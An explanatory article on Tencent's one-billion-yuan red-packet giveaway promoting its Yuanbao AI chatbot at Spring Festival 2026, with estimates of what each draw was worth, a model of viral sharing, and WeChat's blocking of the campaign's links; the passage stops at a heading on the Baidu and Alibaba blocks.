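# Tencent's one-billion-yuan Yuanbao red-packet giveaway, Spring Festival 2026

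## What was Yuanbao, and why did Tencent put a billion yuan behind it?

Yuanbao is an AI chatbot app for the general public that the Chinese internet company Tencent launched in May 2024. From February 1, 2026, to Lunar New Year's Day on February 17, Tencent gave away up to 1 billion yuan (about 143 million US dollars) in cash through the app. The money came in digital red packets, the online version of the red envelopes of cash that Chinese families and friends give one another at the holiday. Users earned chances at a prize by logging in, doing small tasks and passing packets on. Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, hoped the giveaway would do for Yuanbao what red packets had done eleven years earlier for payments on WeChat, the company's messaging app. In November 2026, Tencent acknowledged that Yuanbao had fallen short and that the company had cut its spending on the app.

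WeChat, called Weixin in mainland China, has about 1.4 billion monthly users. People use it to talk to friends and colleagues, pay in shops and use the many services that other companies run inside it. Tencent wanted to repeat the success of WeChat's payment service, WeChat Pay.

### Red packets on WeChat, 2014 and 2015

Tencent added red packets to WeChat in January 2014. The sender puts money into a packet and posts it in a chat. In a chat with one friend, the packet is just a money transfer presented as a gift. In a group, it becomes a game in which the first people to tap get a share and an algorithm sets the size of each share at random (TechNode, *What drives China's fast growing mobile payment market*, 2015). a16z's *Money as Message* points out that this randomness also protects the giver, since someone who draws a few cents will blame bad luck. *Online Red Packets* (Yuan, Liu and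 colleagues, 2017) studied 61 million group packets and seven million users, and found that packets increased participation in the groups and strengthened ties among their members.

The first season was small. *Approaching 5 million WeChat users participated in the lucky money game* (Xiang, 2014) reports that 4.82 million people took part on New Year's Eve 2014 and that the average packet held 10.7 yuan. Tencent counted 16 million packets that night. Xiang also doubted a rumour that the game had already brought WeChat's payment service 100 million accounts.

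The breakthrough Ma had in mind came a year later, on 18 February 2015, at the Spring Festival Gala, the New Year's Eve show of the state broadcaster CCTV. Viewers shook their phones at set moments for a chance at a red packet. *Tech speeds holiday cash gifts* (Shi, 2015) reported that WeChat recorded 11 billion shakes, with a peak of 810 million in one minute at 10:34 pm. Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS (2015) collected complaints from people who had shaken their phones until their arms ached and won nothing, or who had found mostly advertisements.

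Corporate sponsors appear to have supplied the prizes at the 2015 Gala, although press accounts in 2026 said Tencent handed out 500 million yuan in cash. TechNode's *WeChat Payment clear winner in Tencent, Alibaba digital lucky money war* (2015), written nine days after the show, described a mixture of cash and shopping coupons from participating businesses such as JD.com, Huawei and Haier, and PTS also attributed the prizes to sponsors. Tencent paid for its place in the show. IMD's *The red envelope war* puts the price at 7.7 million dollars and a16z at 8.1 million, or roughly 50 million yuan at the exchange rate of the time. That is about a twentieth of what Tencent offered in prizes in 2026.

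The show was valuable because it turned winners into payment customers. WeChat required users to link at least one bank card before they could withdraw their balance or accept a packet above a certain size. Those who left the money where it was had a balance to spend through WeChat. People also sent packets of their own. Users exchanged 1.01 billion packets that day, according to WeChat's count in China Daily's *Tencent gifts red envelopes to employees* (2015), about sixty times as many as on the same night a year before.

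Tencent (2015), in its results for 2014, reported that more than 100 million accounts on WeChat and QQ, its older messaging service, had linked bank cards, and it named red packets as one of the causes. The most widely circulated figure, 200 million newly linked bank accounts, was a rumour that WeChat denied having given out. In the next quarter's results, Tencent (2015) quoted Ma as saying that the packets had "spurred increased adoption of our payment solutions". Monthly users of its mobile payment services then grew by more than seven times over 2015, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2015*. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (2019) reports that Tencent's share of mobile payments rose from 11% to 20% in 2015, while that of Alipay, the Alibaba group's dominant service, fell from 82% to 68%.

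People also kept sending red packets after the holiday. Tencent counted 1.4 billion on the Qixi festival that summer and 2.2 billion on Mid-Autumn Day in September, more than double the total for the night of the Gala (Liu, 2015, *中秋微信红包收发总量达22亿个创新高 超过除夕两倍*).

Tencent was also drawing people to WeChat's payment service by subsidising taxi rides paid for through it. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2019* dates the company's payment infrastructure for desktop computers to 2005 and red packets to 2014. It then describes a campaign, begun in 2016, to sign up physical shops, which brought in tens of millions of merchants with printed QR codes. Red packets brought users to a service that Tencent had been building for nine years, and the shops gave them a reason to keep using it.

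### Yuanbao before the giveaway

Tencent announced the Yuanbao app in mid-May 2024 and released it on 30 May. Until then, the public could reach Tencent's language model, Hunyuan, only through a website and a small program inside WeChat (Zhang, *China's Tencent to Launch New LLM App for Public Use*, 2024). The new app could search, summarise and write (Pandaily, *"Tencent Yuanbao" Launches*, 2024), and it came with ready-made helpers for tasks such as practising spoken English (TechNode, *Tencent launches AI app Yuanbao*, 2024). Tencent was later than ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which had released its own assistant, Doubao, in August 2023.

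For its first months Yuanbao belonged to Tencent's Technology and Engineering Group, the division that builds the company's shared technology. In January 2025 the team moved to the Cloud and Smart Industries Group, which sells cloud computing and business software. Its new head was Wu Zurong, who had worked on the video-conferencing service Tencent Meeting. The people who ran Yuanbao did not run WeChat. NetEase's *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026), an opinion piece published after the outcome was known, argues that this was a weakness because Yuanbao depended on WeChat for its traffic. It also argues that Yuanbao's purpose was unclear, since it might be a consumer product in its own right or a way to promote the cloud business.

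The new team at first released about one version a day. In early 2025 it also added to the app the model of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose chatbot had just become a sensation. Yuanbao's daily users rose tenfold after that, according to Caixin's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). In March 2025 Yuanbao was also the largest advertiser among Chinese AI apps, with 26% of the ad volume, according to China Internet Watch's *AI apps battle for China's mobile mindshare*. KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* cites an estimate by AppGrowing, a firm that tracks advertising, that spending on Yuanbao's ads had reached nearly 6 billion yuan by July. If the estimate is roughly right, Tencent had already spent several times as much on ordinary advertising as it later put into the giveaway.

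An app's monthly active users are the different people who open it at least once in a month, and its daily active users are those who open it on a given day. If a hundred people each open an app once a month, it has a hundred monthly users but about three daily users on average; if they all open it every day, it has a hundred of each. A giveaway can raise the monthly figure by attracting people who don't intend to return, because opening the app once is enough to be counted for that month. Michigan Public (2026), reporting on that winter's chatbot promotions, quoted a man who had tried a chatbot for a free milk tea: "After that, I didn't use it again."

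The figures also use different units. Tencent counts WeChat accounts, and one person may have two. The research firm iResearch counts devices. QuestMobile, which produces most of the figures for Chinese chatbots, counts stand-alone AI apps separately from AI features inside other apps. This distinction affects Yuanbao a good deal, because Tencent had also built Yuanbao's functions into dozens of its other products, including QQ Music and Tencent Meeting. Someone who used Yuanbao only inside another Tencent app would not be counted in the Yuanbao app's total.

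With those cautions, Yuanbao ranked third before the campaign, with 32.9 million monthly users in September 2025, as Caixin's *Alibaba, Ant Race to Catch Rivals in China's AI App Boom* (2025) reported. Doubao had 172 million, about five times as many. DeepSeek had 145 million, according to the QuestMobile figure that Parameter reported. Yuanbao was also at growing risk of losing third place. Alibaba relaunched its assistant as the Qwen app in November, and the app passed 30 million monthly users within 23 days.

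### What Ma Huateng told the staff

Tencent announced the giveaway on 25 January 2026, and Ma spoke about it the next day at the company's annual staff meeting. Wu (2026) covered the speech for the newspaper Securities Times in *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻*. Ma began by reassuring staff that every company has its own genes and constitution, and that Tencent's style is to advance steadily at its own pace. He described a year of rebuilding the Hunyuan team under a new chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, and revealed Yuanbao Pai, a feature that would let friends and the AI talk together in group chats. He then said he hoped the billion-yuan giveaway would bring back the WeChat red packet moment of 2015.

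*春节红包大战,是互联网从流量博弈到AI智能生态的变革* (Qingshan, 2026) reports that he also explained the choice of cash, saying Tencent would return saved marketing money directly to users so that people could enjoy grabbing red packets again. This makes some sense after a year of heavy advertising, with Yuanbao in a distant third place. Tencent pays for an advertisement whether or not anyone responds, while a prize goes to someone who has at least opened the app.

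The billion yuan is harder to reconcile with the talk of a steady pace. Ma might have answered that Tencent was being selective. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes!* (2026) quoted him calling AI the company's "only significant investment" and noted that Tencent had stayed out of large cash-subsidy battles for years. It also reported a market view that management was determined not to lose ground in AI.

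Others went further and read the campaign as a defence of WeChat. Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* argues this most clearly. Tencent's strength is that people start from its social apps when they want to get something done. If they get used to asking Doubao or Qwen first, Tencent loses that advantage, even if they still use WeChat to chat. The giveaway tied cash to sharing across WeChat and QQ to build a different habit before that one formed. A month earlier, Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) had similarly described the whole contest as a struggle over where people enter the digital world. Alibaba, for example, was connecting Qwen to its shopping, payment, map and travel services, so that a user could order and pay for lunch through Qwen without using WeChat.

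None of these writers cites evidence from inside Tencent that this was the motive, and Ma's reported remarks do not mention it, so it remains an inference, though a good one. It explains why a company that already reaches nearly everyone in China would pay them to open a second app, which the wish to relive 2015 does not explain by itself. If Tencent wanted to keep people from taking their questions elsewhere, success was also harder to achieve than if it only wanted more Yuanbao users, because a new user who went on asking Doubao was hardly a gain.

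### Would a chatbot hold people as a wallet had?

Ma's comparison is fair in that Tencent was the challenger in both years, facing a dominant rival but able to draw on WeChat's vast social network. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the product Tencent was paying people to try.

In 2015, people learned what WeChat's payment service was for by using it, because every red packet they sent or received was a payment through WeChat. A cash prize from Yuanbao doesn't show people what the chatbot is for. Winners learn that it gives away money at New Year, but they may still have no idea what to ask it in March.

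Payment services also improve as other people join. Ten users form 45 pairs who can pay each other, and twenty form 190. Each new user or shop makes the service more useful to everyone already on it, so a short burst of recruits can have lasting effects. The other campaigns of 2015 suggest that the cash mattered less than the network. Alipay gave out its own red packets that season and drew more than 100 million participants in the four days after New Year's Eve, yet it lost market share over the year because people did not hold their family conversations there. A chatbot hardly becomes more useful to one person when others join, since Yuanbao translates a text no better if the user's cousin also uses it.

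People who had set up a mobile wallet also had reasons to keep using it. Their bank card was already linked, and they could spend any balance left in the wallet. Tencent added another reason in March 2016, when it began charging users who withdrew more than a set amount to their banks. It did so to recover bank fees, which had passed 300 million yuan in a single month. The NetEase commentary contrasts this with AI, where people can keep Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Yuanbao on one phone and use whichever works best, so a red packet may get them to try an app but not necessarily to keep using it.

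That was written with hindsight, but there is independent evidence for it. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026), which summarises a QuestMobile report, puts the total monthly users of China's stand-alone AI apps at 499 million by May 2026. Doubao had 382 million, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. Those three figures add up to 679 million, 180 million more than the total, so many people must have used more than one of the apps. If each of these people used all three, and so was counted two extra times, there would be at least 90 million of them. The true number is probably higher.

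People had been switching between chatbots for some time before the giveaway, without being paid to. In the iResearch report *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告*, Li (2025) shows that DeepSeek grew from 18.9 million devices in January 2025 to more than 100 million in March. Li attributes this to unsettled technology, which lets a company with a better model win users whom others have paid to attract. KrASIA's *ByteDance's Doubao widens lead over DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's monthly users then fell by 4% in August, with many switching to Doubao, which had added features such as real-time video calls. Yuanbao's own fastest growth had come from offering DeepSeek's model, which any competitor could also offer.

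People use AI apps often enough to weaken the NetEase commentary's objection that payment, unlike chatting with an AI, is a frequent necessity. Users in QuestMobile's report opened AI apps 92.7 times a month on average, for a total of 183 minutes. That is about three two-minute visits a day, which is close to how people use a mobile wallet. WeChat Pay also succeeded without displacing Alipay, which still had 68% of the market after the year of its defeat. WeChat Pay only had to be a second wallet, because people always had some friend whose red packet they could open only on WeChat. Yuanbao needs a comparable reason for satisfied Doubao users to open a second assistant.

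For the analogy to hold, an assistant would need to become more useful as more of a user's friends used it. Yuanbao Pai was Tencent's attempt at this. If a group plans its holiday or watches a film with the AI taking part, each member has a reason to use Yuanbao because the others do. But the groups already existed on WeChat and would have to be persuaded to move. The assistant would also need to hold something that a user could not easily take elsewhere, such as a long memory of past conversations or permission to book and pay on the user's behalf. An assistant that can spend a user's money is somewhat like a linked card, and Alibaba was closer to that with Qwen than Tencent was with Yuanbao.

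Lastly, collecting the reward would have to tie people to the app. In 2015 anyone who wanted to withdraw ten yuan had to link a bank card first, and the card stayed linked after the holiday. Yuanbao's draws rewarded logging in, small tasks and sharing, and a person could do all of that and still ask Doubao their next question.

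## How could a user win money, and how much was a typical win?

Anyone who installed the current version of the Yuanbao app could win money through draws on the campaign page. Users drew more than 3.6 billion times, so if Tencent paid out the whole billion yuan, the average draw paid at most 0.28 yuan, or about four US cents. Tencent initially offered 100 top prizes of 10,000 yuan each.

### From installing the app to collecting the money

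Tencent opened advance registration a week before the start, and users who signed up early received extra draws, as Wallstreetcn reported. To take part, users needed version 2.55.0 or later of the Yuanbao app, according to 刺猬公社's *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026). People without the app had to install it, whereas most of those playing for red packets in 2015 were already using WeChat.

The campaign opened at midnight on 1 February under the slogan "Get on Yuanbao, Share 1 Billion". *Tencent Wrongly Accused! Users Mistake Yuanbao for Insurance Platform, Demand Refunds* describes two main activities, a prize draw on the campaign's main page and a set of packets that users unlocked with New Year blessings.

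*2026年春节红包大战打响* (杨, 2026), in the newspaper China Securities Journal, reports that users received a cash packet for logging in each day, with no further conditions, and could then earn draws by completing tasks such as holding a conversation with the AI. *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users," WeChat has finally taken* (Huang, 2026) quotes an internal Tencent letter saying that users could receive a basic packet without getting friends to help or collecting cards. 刺猬公社 treats the report of this letter as unconfirmed, but the letter's description of the basic packet agrees with the newspaper's.

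Yuanbao's users got something on the first day just for opening the app. The search company Baidu required more of its users that winter. It offered 500 million yuan through its own AI assistant and ran four rounds of card collecting, with 10,000 yuan for the first 1,000 people to complete a rare set and nothing for an incomplete set.

Users could also earn an extra draw by sharing a red packet when another person claimed money from it. 刺猬公社 puts the limit at 30 extra draws but doesn't say over what period. At 0.28 yuan a draw, sharing could add at most about 8 yuan if the limit covered the whole campaign, or about 142 yuan if it reset daily, allowing 510 extra draws over 17 days. Sharing became harder on 4 February, when WeChat stopped the links from opening directly.

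The last step was to move the winnings to the user's WeChat wallet balance. Huang calls 4 February the first withdrawal day, so a person who won in the opening minutes had to wait about three days for the money. The wait gave early winners a reason to keep the app until then, whether or not Tencent intended it.

Once the money reached WeChat, a winner could spend it in a shop or send it to someone else without opening Yuanbao again. Unlike the winnings of 2015, the money did nothing to keep people using the service Tencent was promoting.

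### What the prizes were

Before the giveaway began, Li (2026) reported in *Tencent tests AI social networking* that the ordinary prizes would be cash packets of random size. Tencent advertised single packets of up to 10,000 yuan, which was also the value of the rarest prize, the Xiaoma card. "Xiaoma" means "little horse", and the holiday began a Year of the Horse. The character for horse is also the surname of Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma.

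Tencent published its totals on 17 February, and Deep News summarises them in *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*. The totals show that people used some ways to win more than others.

| Prize | How a user got it | Tencent's count |
|---|---|---|
| Main-page prizes | Using draws earned by logging in, doing tasks or sharing | More than 3.6 billion draws |
| Shared red packets | Claiming money from a packet that another user passed on | More than 210 million claims, by over 34 million people |
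| Blessing packets | Giving Yuanbao the right phrase or answer | More than 64 million unlocked |
| Yuanbao Pai packets | Taking part in Yuanbao's group chats | More than 11 million |
| Xiaoma cards | Luck | 100, worth 10,000 yuan each |
| New Xiaoma cards | Luck, on Lunar New Year's Eve | 100, all gone within eight hours |

On 6 February, with the campaign already under way, Tencent announced another activity, in which users would earn cash by interacting with an animated Yuanbao character in the app, according to Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App*.

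A shared red packet held money for several people. Friends emptied more than 21 million of these packets. People made 210 million claims in total, so the emptied packets held at most about ten portions each on average. Each person who claimed from shared packets did so about six times on average.

The same figures show that sharing produced at most about 6% of the 3.6 billion draws, even if every one of the 210 million claims earned the sharer a draw. The true figure was probably lower, because some sharers must have reached their limit. Nearly all the draws therefore came from people logging in and doing tasks, although many of them may have first heard of the campaign through a shared packet.

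### What a draw was worth

The odds and averages here are arithmetic on Tencent's totals, not figures that Tencent supplied. The basic sum is short:

1,000,000,000 yuan ÷ 3,600,000,000 draws ≈ 0.28 yuan per draw

This average is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the money went to the main page. The billion yuan also covered the shared packets, the blessing packets and the packets in Yuanbao Pai. Adding those claims to the draws gives nearly 3.9 billion occasions on which a user might have received something, and lowers the average to 0.26 yuan. Any login packets that Tencent did not count among the draws would lower it further.

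The average win may have been larger than the average amount per draw, because Tencent counted all draws and some may have won nothing. If every draw won money, the average win was at most 0.28 yuan. If only one draw in ten did, the average win could have been as much as 2.80 yuan, but a user would have needed ten draws on average to get one, so the expected value of a day's draws is the same in both cases.

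Most people probably got less than the average from a draw, because a few larger prizes pull an average up. Suppose 100 draws pay 28 yuan in total, and one of them pays 10 yuan. The other 99 then average 0.18 yuan. Tencent's packets varied in size, so there must have been a similar effect on the main page, though the totals don't show how large it was.

The average WeChat packet on New Year's Eve 2014 held 10.7 yuan, at least 38 times as much as one of these draws, but that money came from friends and relatives.

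### The chance of a Xiaoma card

The 100 original Xiaoma cards cost Tencent 1 million yuan, or 0.1% of the pool. If all of them came from the main-page draws, the chance of winning one was about 1 in 36 million per draw. If Tencent gave some out in other ways, the chance was lower. A ticket in China's Double Colour Ball lottery is about twice as likely to win the top prize as a draw with a 1-in-36-million chance. That prize is usually worth millions of yuan, but a ticket costs money and a Yuanbao draw was free.

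The second hundred cards improved the odds for people drawing on New Year's Eve. Deep News does not give their value. If they also came from the main page, the chance of getting a card of either kind was about 1 in 18 million per draw over the whole campaign. People drew about 225 million times on an average day. If New Year's Eve was an average day, the chance that night was much better, about 1 in 2.25 million per draw, even if all the day's draws fell within the eight hours before the cards ran out. More draws that evening would have lowered the chance.

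Baidu put a larger share of its money into top prizes than Tencent did. Its thousand awards of 10,000 yuan come to 10 million yuan, or 2% of its pool, which is twenty times the proportion that Tencent set aside for the original Xiaoma cards. Tencent kept nearly all its money for small packets, which suits a campaign meant to reach as many people as possible, since a million yuan pays for either 100 Xiaoma cards or more than 3.5 million average draws.

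Still, the cards probably helped the campaign out of proportion to their cost. Somebody won the first one 44 seconds after the opening, and an early winner shows everyone else that the prize is real. Deep News describes a frenzy over the cards. They also let Tencent advertise prizes of 10,000 yuan while paying out an average of a few cents.

### One user over seventeen days

A user who logged in every day from 1 to 17 February and did enough tasks to earn ten draws a day would have had 170 draws. At 0.28 yuan each, this user could expect to win at most about 47 yuan, or a little under seven dollars. The user's chance of winning one of the original Xiaoma cards was about 1 in 212,000, which accounts for about 0.05 yuan of the 47.

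The estimate is also slightly high for another reason. Tencent's figure of 3.6 billion draws covers the 16 days before the 17th, but the campaign was due to run through the 17th. If people drew at the usual rate that day, the same money was spread over about 3.8 billion draws, and our user's 170 draws were worth at most about 44 yuan.

Most people also made fewer than ten draws a day. More than 34 million people claimed money from shared packets, so at least that many took part. Even if nobody else used the main page, they averaged about 106 draws each, or between six and seven a day. Split among at least 34 million people, the one billion yuan comes to an average of at most about 29 yuan each for the entire campaign, and less if many people joined without claiming a shared packet.

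If each draw took a minute to earn and use, our user earned less than 17 yuan an hour, which is poor pay. Some tasks may have been quicker, and some people no doubt enjoyed them, but the money alone does not explain why people kept coming back.

### Did Tencent pay out the whole billion?

Tencent offered up to 1 billion yuan but has not clearly confirmed that users received the full amount. Its closing report, as summarised by Deep News, describes the campaign as having distributed 1 billion yuan. The report gives the numbers of draws, claims and special cards, but no total for the money that reached users.

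Some of the money could have gone unclaimed. If a user posted a packet in a quiet group, several portions might have remained, and a person who won a few cents might never have withdrawn them. Tencent may have returned such money to the pool or kept it. If it paid out 800 million yuan, for example, the average draw was worth at most 0.22 yuan, and our user's 170 draws came to about 38 yuan.

There is no particular sign that Tencent gave away much less than the one billion yuan it advertised. It had good reason to spend the money, and it was still adding ways to win in the second week. But one billion yuan is the amount Tencent offered, so any average win calculated from it is a maximum.

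### Why people came back for so little

Paying a flat 0.28 yuan for each draw would have cost Tencent the same, but users would have known by the second day exactly what they would get on the third, and many would have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. With random packets, the next one could always be bigger. Users also lost nothing but a little time on a disappointing draw, so there was little to put them off.

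Yuanbao users could not tell which draw would bring a good prize, much as gamblers cannot tell when a slot machine will pay out. In experiments by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues, pigeons that received food after a similarly unpredictable number of pecks kept pecking quickly, with hardly a pause. Unlike a gambler, who can keep playing until the money runs out, a Yuanbao user who ran out of draws had to do another task, find someone to claim a packet, or wait for the next day.

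A new packet became available at midnight each day. Deep News reports that users claimed packets fastest then, and that they stayed up to collect them. Tencent gave people a reason to open the app every day by spreading the draws over 17 days, ending on New Year's Day, instead of handing them all out on 1 February.

In a research note that 杨 cites, analysts at the bank Citi argued that the red packets were meant to get people into the habit of using AI, and that this repeated use mattered more than the money. Tencent's campaign was long enough for the seven to ten days of frequent use that Citi described. If users came to depend on an assistant in that time, Citi expected that more of them might stay after the holiday than had stayed with earlier internet products.

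The rewards encouraged two different habits. The tasks gave people practice in using the AI, and someone who asked Yuanbao a question to earn a draw might find the answer useful and ask another. The login packet rewarded only opening the app, so a user could stay up until midnight to collect it without asking the AI anything. The midnight rush is good evidence that people had learned when the money arrived, but weaker evidence of the dependence on an assistant that Citi had in mind. That dependence would have led people to use the app whenever they had something to ask.

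## How did the giveaway spread through WeChat, and why did WeChat block its links?

Yuanbao's users spread the giveaway by posting red-packet links in their WeChat group chats. Each person who claimed money through a link earned the poster another draw, which gave users a reason to post widely. On the morning of 4 February, three and a half days into the campaign, WeChat stopped the links from opening. Users had complained that links were flooding their group chats, and WeChat had years earlier banned rewards for sharing. Within two days it also blocked red-packet links from Baidu and Alibaba.

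### Yuanbao's ways into WeChat

Tencent had been bringing Yuanbao into WeChat for about a year. TechNode's *Tencent tests Yuanbao AI assistant within WeChat expanding its role beyond chat* (2025) described a version that people could pin to the top of their chat list and use to summarise articles or ask about pictures and files. Wu reported that by January 2026 Yuanbao also worked in WeChat's official accounts, where businesses and publishers post articles, and in the comments under videos on WeChat.

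Unlike these features, which only made the assistant familiar, the giveaway gave people a reason to install the separate Yuanbao app. People came across the giveaway in their WeChat chats, and Yuanbao paid their winnings into their WeChat balance, so they did not need another wallet. Yuanbao Pai, the app's group-chat feature, opened for public testing on the first day of the campaign, according to the technology news site DoNews. Users could invite friends to it from WeChat and QQ.

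The giveaway spread mainly through existing WeChat groups. In *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations* (2026), the commentator Ma Jinnan pointed out that Yuanbao had no social network of its own. People's relatives, neighbours, classmates and colleagues were already together on WeChat. A link posted there could reach a hundred people who had never opened Yuanbao, without Tencent having to buy an advertisement.

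### The sharing loop

One packet could lead to many more:

1. A Yuanbao user posts a link to a shared red packet in a WeChat group.
2. The other members see a message telling them that this person has sent them a cash red packet.
3. Someone taps the link and claims part of the money, installing Yuanbao first if necessary.
4. The user who posted the link receives one more draw for each person who claims, up to a limit of 30.
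5. Anyone who has claimed can now post a packet in other groups and earn draws in the same way.

The message looked much like the packets that friends send one another at New Year, so people had a reason to tap it before they knew what Yuanbao was. The limit of 30 draws also encouraged users to post in a large group or in several groups, since a family group of eight has only seven other members.

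An average draw paid at most 0.28 yuan, but posting a link took only a few seconds and mostly inconvenienced other people. Suppose a user posts a packet in a group of 200 and ten members claim from it. The user earns ten draws, worth at most 2.80 yuan on average. The ten claimants also get a little money, while the other 189 members get only an interruption. Few people would bother 189 acquaintances one by one for 2.80 yuan, but in a group chat they can do it with one message.

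### When sharing grows and when it dies out

Whether a loop like this keeps growing depends on how many new sharers each sharer brings in, on average. This number is usually called k:

k = people who see a sharer's links × fraction who claim for the first time × fraction of those who go on to share

The value of k is 100 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 1.2 if 100 people see a user's links, 4% of them become new claimants, and 30% of those claimants also share. The table is based on 1,000 initial sharers and the assumption that each person shares in only one round.

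| k | New sharers in round 1 | In round 5 | In round 10 | All sharers so far, including the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 800 | 328 | 107 | 4,571 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 2,488 | 6,192 | 32,150 |

Each round of sharing is larger than the last when k is above 1 and smaller when k is below 1. Sharing that fades can still be worth paying for, because the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − k) times the starting number. The original 1,000 sharers eventually become 5,000 if k is 0.8 and 10,000 if it is 0.9. A company that can reach millions of people directly, as Tencent can, may therefore gain a great deal even if k stays below 1.

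The spread also depended on the length of a round, the time people took to claim a packet and post their own. The links worked for about 82 hours before WeChat blocked them. If 1,000 people started sharing and each sharer brought in 1.2 new ones on average, one-day rounds would have left time for three full rounds, with 1,728 sharers in the third. Three-hour rounds would have left time for 27, with about 137,000 sharers in the last. Cash packets in a group chat are likely to spread quickly because latecomers get nothing once the money runs out.

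In a real campaign, k soon falls because people belong to overlapping groups, so later links increasingly reach people who have already claimed a red packet or decided to ignore the links. Even without a block, k would eventually have fallen below 1.

### How many people the shared packets reached

Tencent did not publish k for the giveaway, and nobody can calculate it from the published totals. More than 34 million people claimed money from shared packets, according to the closing report that Deep News summarised. If 3.4 million users had each attracted ten friends who shared nothing themselves, about 34 million people would have claimed money with a k of zero. A few thousand initial sharers could have produced the same total over many rounds with a k above 1.

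The 34 million figure measures how many people the sharing reached, not how many new users it brought in. It also includes people who had used Yuanbao before the campaign, since they could claim from one another's packets too. Some newcomers, meanwhile, will have installed the app after hearing of the giveaway elsewhere, without ever claiming from a shared packet.

The 34 million people made 210 million claims from shared packets. Each person can have had only one first claim, so about 176 million claims, or 84%, came from people who had claimed from a shared packet before.

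Tencent's rule encouraged this. 刺猬公社 wrote that a sharer earned a draw when someone claimed a packet through the link, and did not mention whether that person had to be new to Yuanbao. Two existing users could therefore earn draws by exchanging packets. Ma Jinnan reported that some people had reputedly set up "mutual-aid groups" to do this, partly to keep the links out of their ordinary chats. Such a group can keep producing claims and draws while k stays near zero, because its members are all already playing.

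Relatively few players could also annoy many people. The 34 million were about 2.4% of WeChat's monthly users, or roughly five people in a group of 200. If each of them posted two packets a day, everyone in the group would see ten of these messages daily.

### What happened on 4 February

Complaints began well before the block. On 2 February, Ma Jinnan described how links were filling work, family, neighbourhood and alumni groups, and how administrators were removing members who kept posting them. People were already joking that Zhang Xiaolong, WeChat's founder, would not put up with the links for long.

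At 10:26 a.m. on 4 February, WeChat published a statement naming Yuanbao. It said it had received complaints that the campaign used tasks and red packets to induce people to share links frequently in groups. WeChat said this disrupted the platform and harassed its users. It restricted the links immediately, so they no longer opened directly inside WeChat.

Users who tapped a link now saw a warning that the page contained content inducing them to share. They could still reach the packet by copying the address into a web browser, as Huang explained. The timing was bad for Yuanbao because winners could first withdraw their money that same day.

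Yuanbao replied about ten or fifteen minutes later on Xiaohongshu, a social network that Tencent does not run. It said it was urgently changing how sharing worked and would release the new version as soon as possible. It did not dispute WeChat's decision. Later that day, DoNews reported that the campaign had changed to password red packets.

A password red packet replaces the link with a piece of text. The sender posts the text in a chat, and the recipient copies it, leaves WeChat and opens Yuanbao to claim the money. Anyone who doesn't have the app must find and install it. Some people give up at each extra step. If k, the average number of new sharers each sharer brings in, had been 1.2 and the switch to passwords halved the number of people who claimed, k would have dropped to 0.6. Every 1,000 sharers would then lead to only 1,500 more in total, however long the campaign ran.

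Tencent has not published daily figures showing how much sharing fell after WeChat blocked the links. By then, Yuanbao had led Apple's chart of free apps in China for four days running, up from between fifth and tenth place. The links had worked for the first three and a half days of the giveaway, when the fewest people had tired of it.

Two days after the block, Tencent announced red packets that people could win by interacting with the animated Yuanbao character. These suited a campaign that could no longer rely on links, because people could win them without posting in a WeChat group. However, Tencent may have planned them long before.

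### The rule on induced sharing

WeChat calls rewarding people for forwarding links "induced sharing", and it had acted against it long before Yuanbao existed. In May 2019 it announced that programs and accounts could not lure people into posting about their products on Moments, where users share updates with friends (Zhao, 2019, *WeChat Cracks Down on Accounts Offering Incentives to Share*). The offenders it named included Liulishuo and Mint Reading, two English-learning apps that had offered gifts or money towards tuition to users who posted links, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent's WeChat blocks learning apps from incentivising users to spam*. WeChat threatened to close the accounts of repeat offenders.

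That October, WeChat tightened its rules on external links, which lead out of WeChat to other companies' pages. Graziani (2019), in *An in depth look at WeChat's new rules on incentivized sharing*, called them WeChat's most rigorous policy so far. The rules banned rewards for downloading an app and heavily restricted group-buying offers, which give people a discount for recruiting others. According to The Egg, a marketing agency, they also banned requiring people to forward messages to get a discount or join a promotion. WeChat could restrict access to links that broke the rules, or temporarily block the offender's account or its ability to share.

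Yuanbao's campaign closely fitted this description. It gave people extra chances to win cash when others made claims through their links. It also paid people to install an app, which the 2019 rules had banned separately, although WeChat's complaint on 4 February was about sharing. The penalty was mild by the standards of those rules. WeChat blocked the links, but people could still discuss the giveaway, search for the app and receive their winnings through WeChat.

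The rules also protect WeChat's business. Graziani noted that the 2019 version forbade outside services that resembled WeChat's own features. That ban mainly helps WeChat. Because it was in the same policy as the ban on spam, which helps every user, WeChat's rivals had some reason to suspect its motives even when it was enforcing the spam rules.

### The alleged letter defending Yuanbao

On 2 February, two days before the block, the news site The Paper reported on the unconfirmed internal Tencent letter that Huang quoted. According to the letter, Yuanbao was not breaking the rule, but this is weak evidence of what Tencent's managers thought.

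According to the letter, the basic packet came without conditions, which made the campaign "fundamentally different" from the malicious marketing that WeChat opposed, and the same standard applied in principle to other companies' promotions.

Users could claim the basic red packet without conditions, but they could earn extra draws by sharing the giveaway. These draws rewarded users for recruiting others, which is why people flooded WeChat groups with links.

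The letter focused on whether the campaign's purpose was malicious, while WeChat's statement focused on what had happened in the groups. If the letter is genuine, Tencent's preliminary view on 2 February was that the campaign could continue, and complaints over the next two days may have changed that view. The letter's tone suggests, but does not prove, that it came from people responsible for WeChat's rules, since it set out the platform's position and promised to listen to users.

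### The blocks on Baidu and Alibaba

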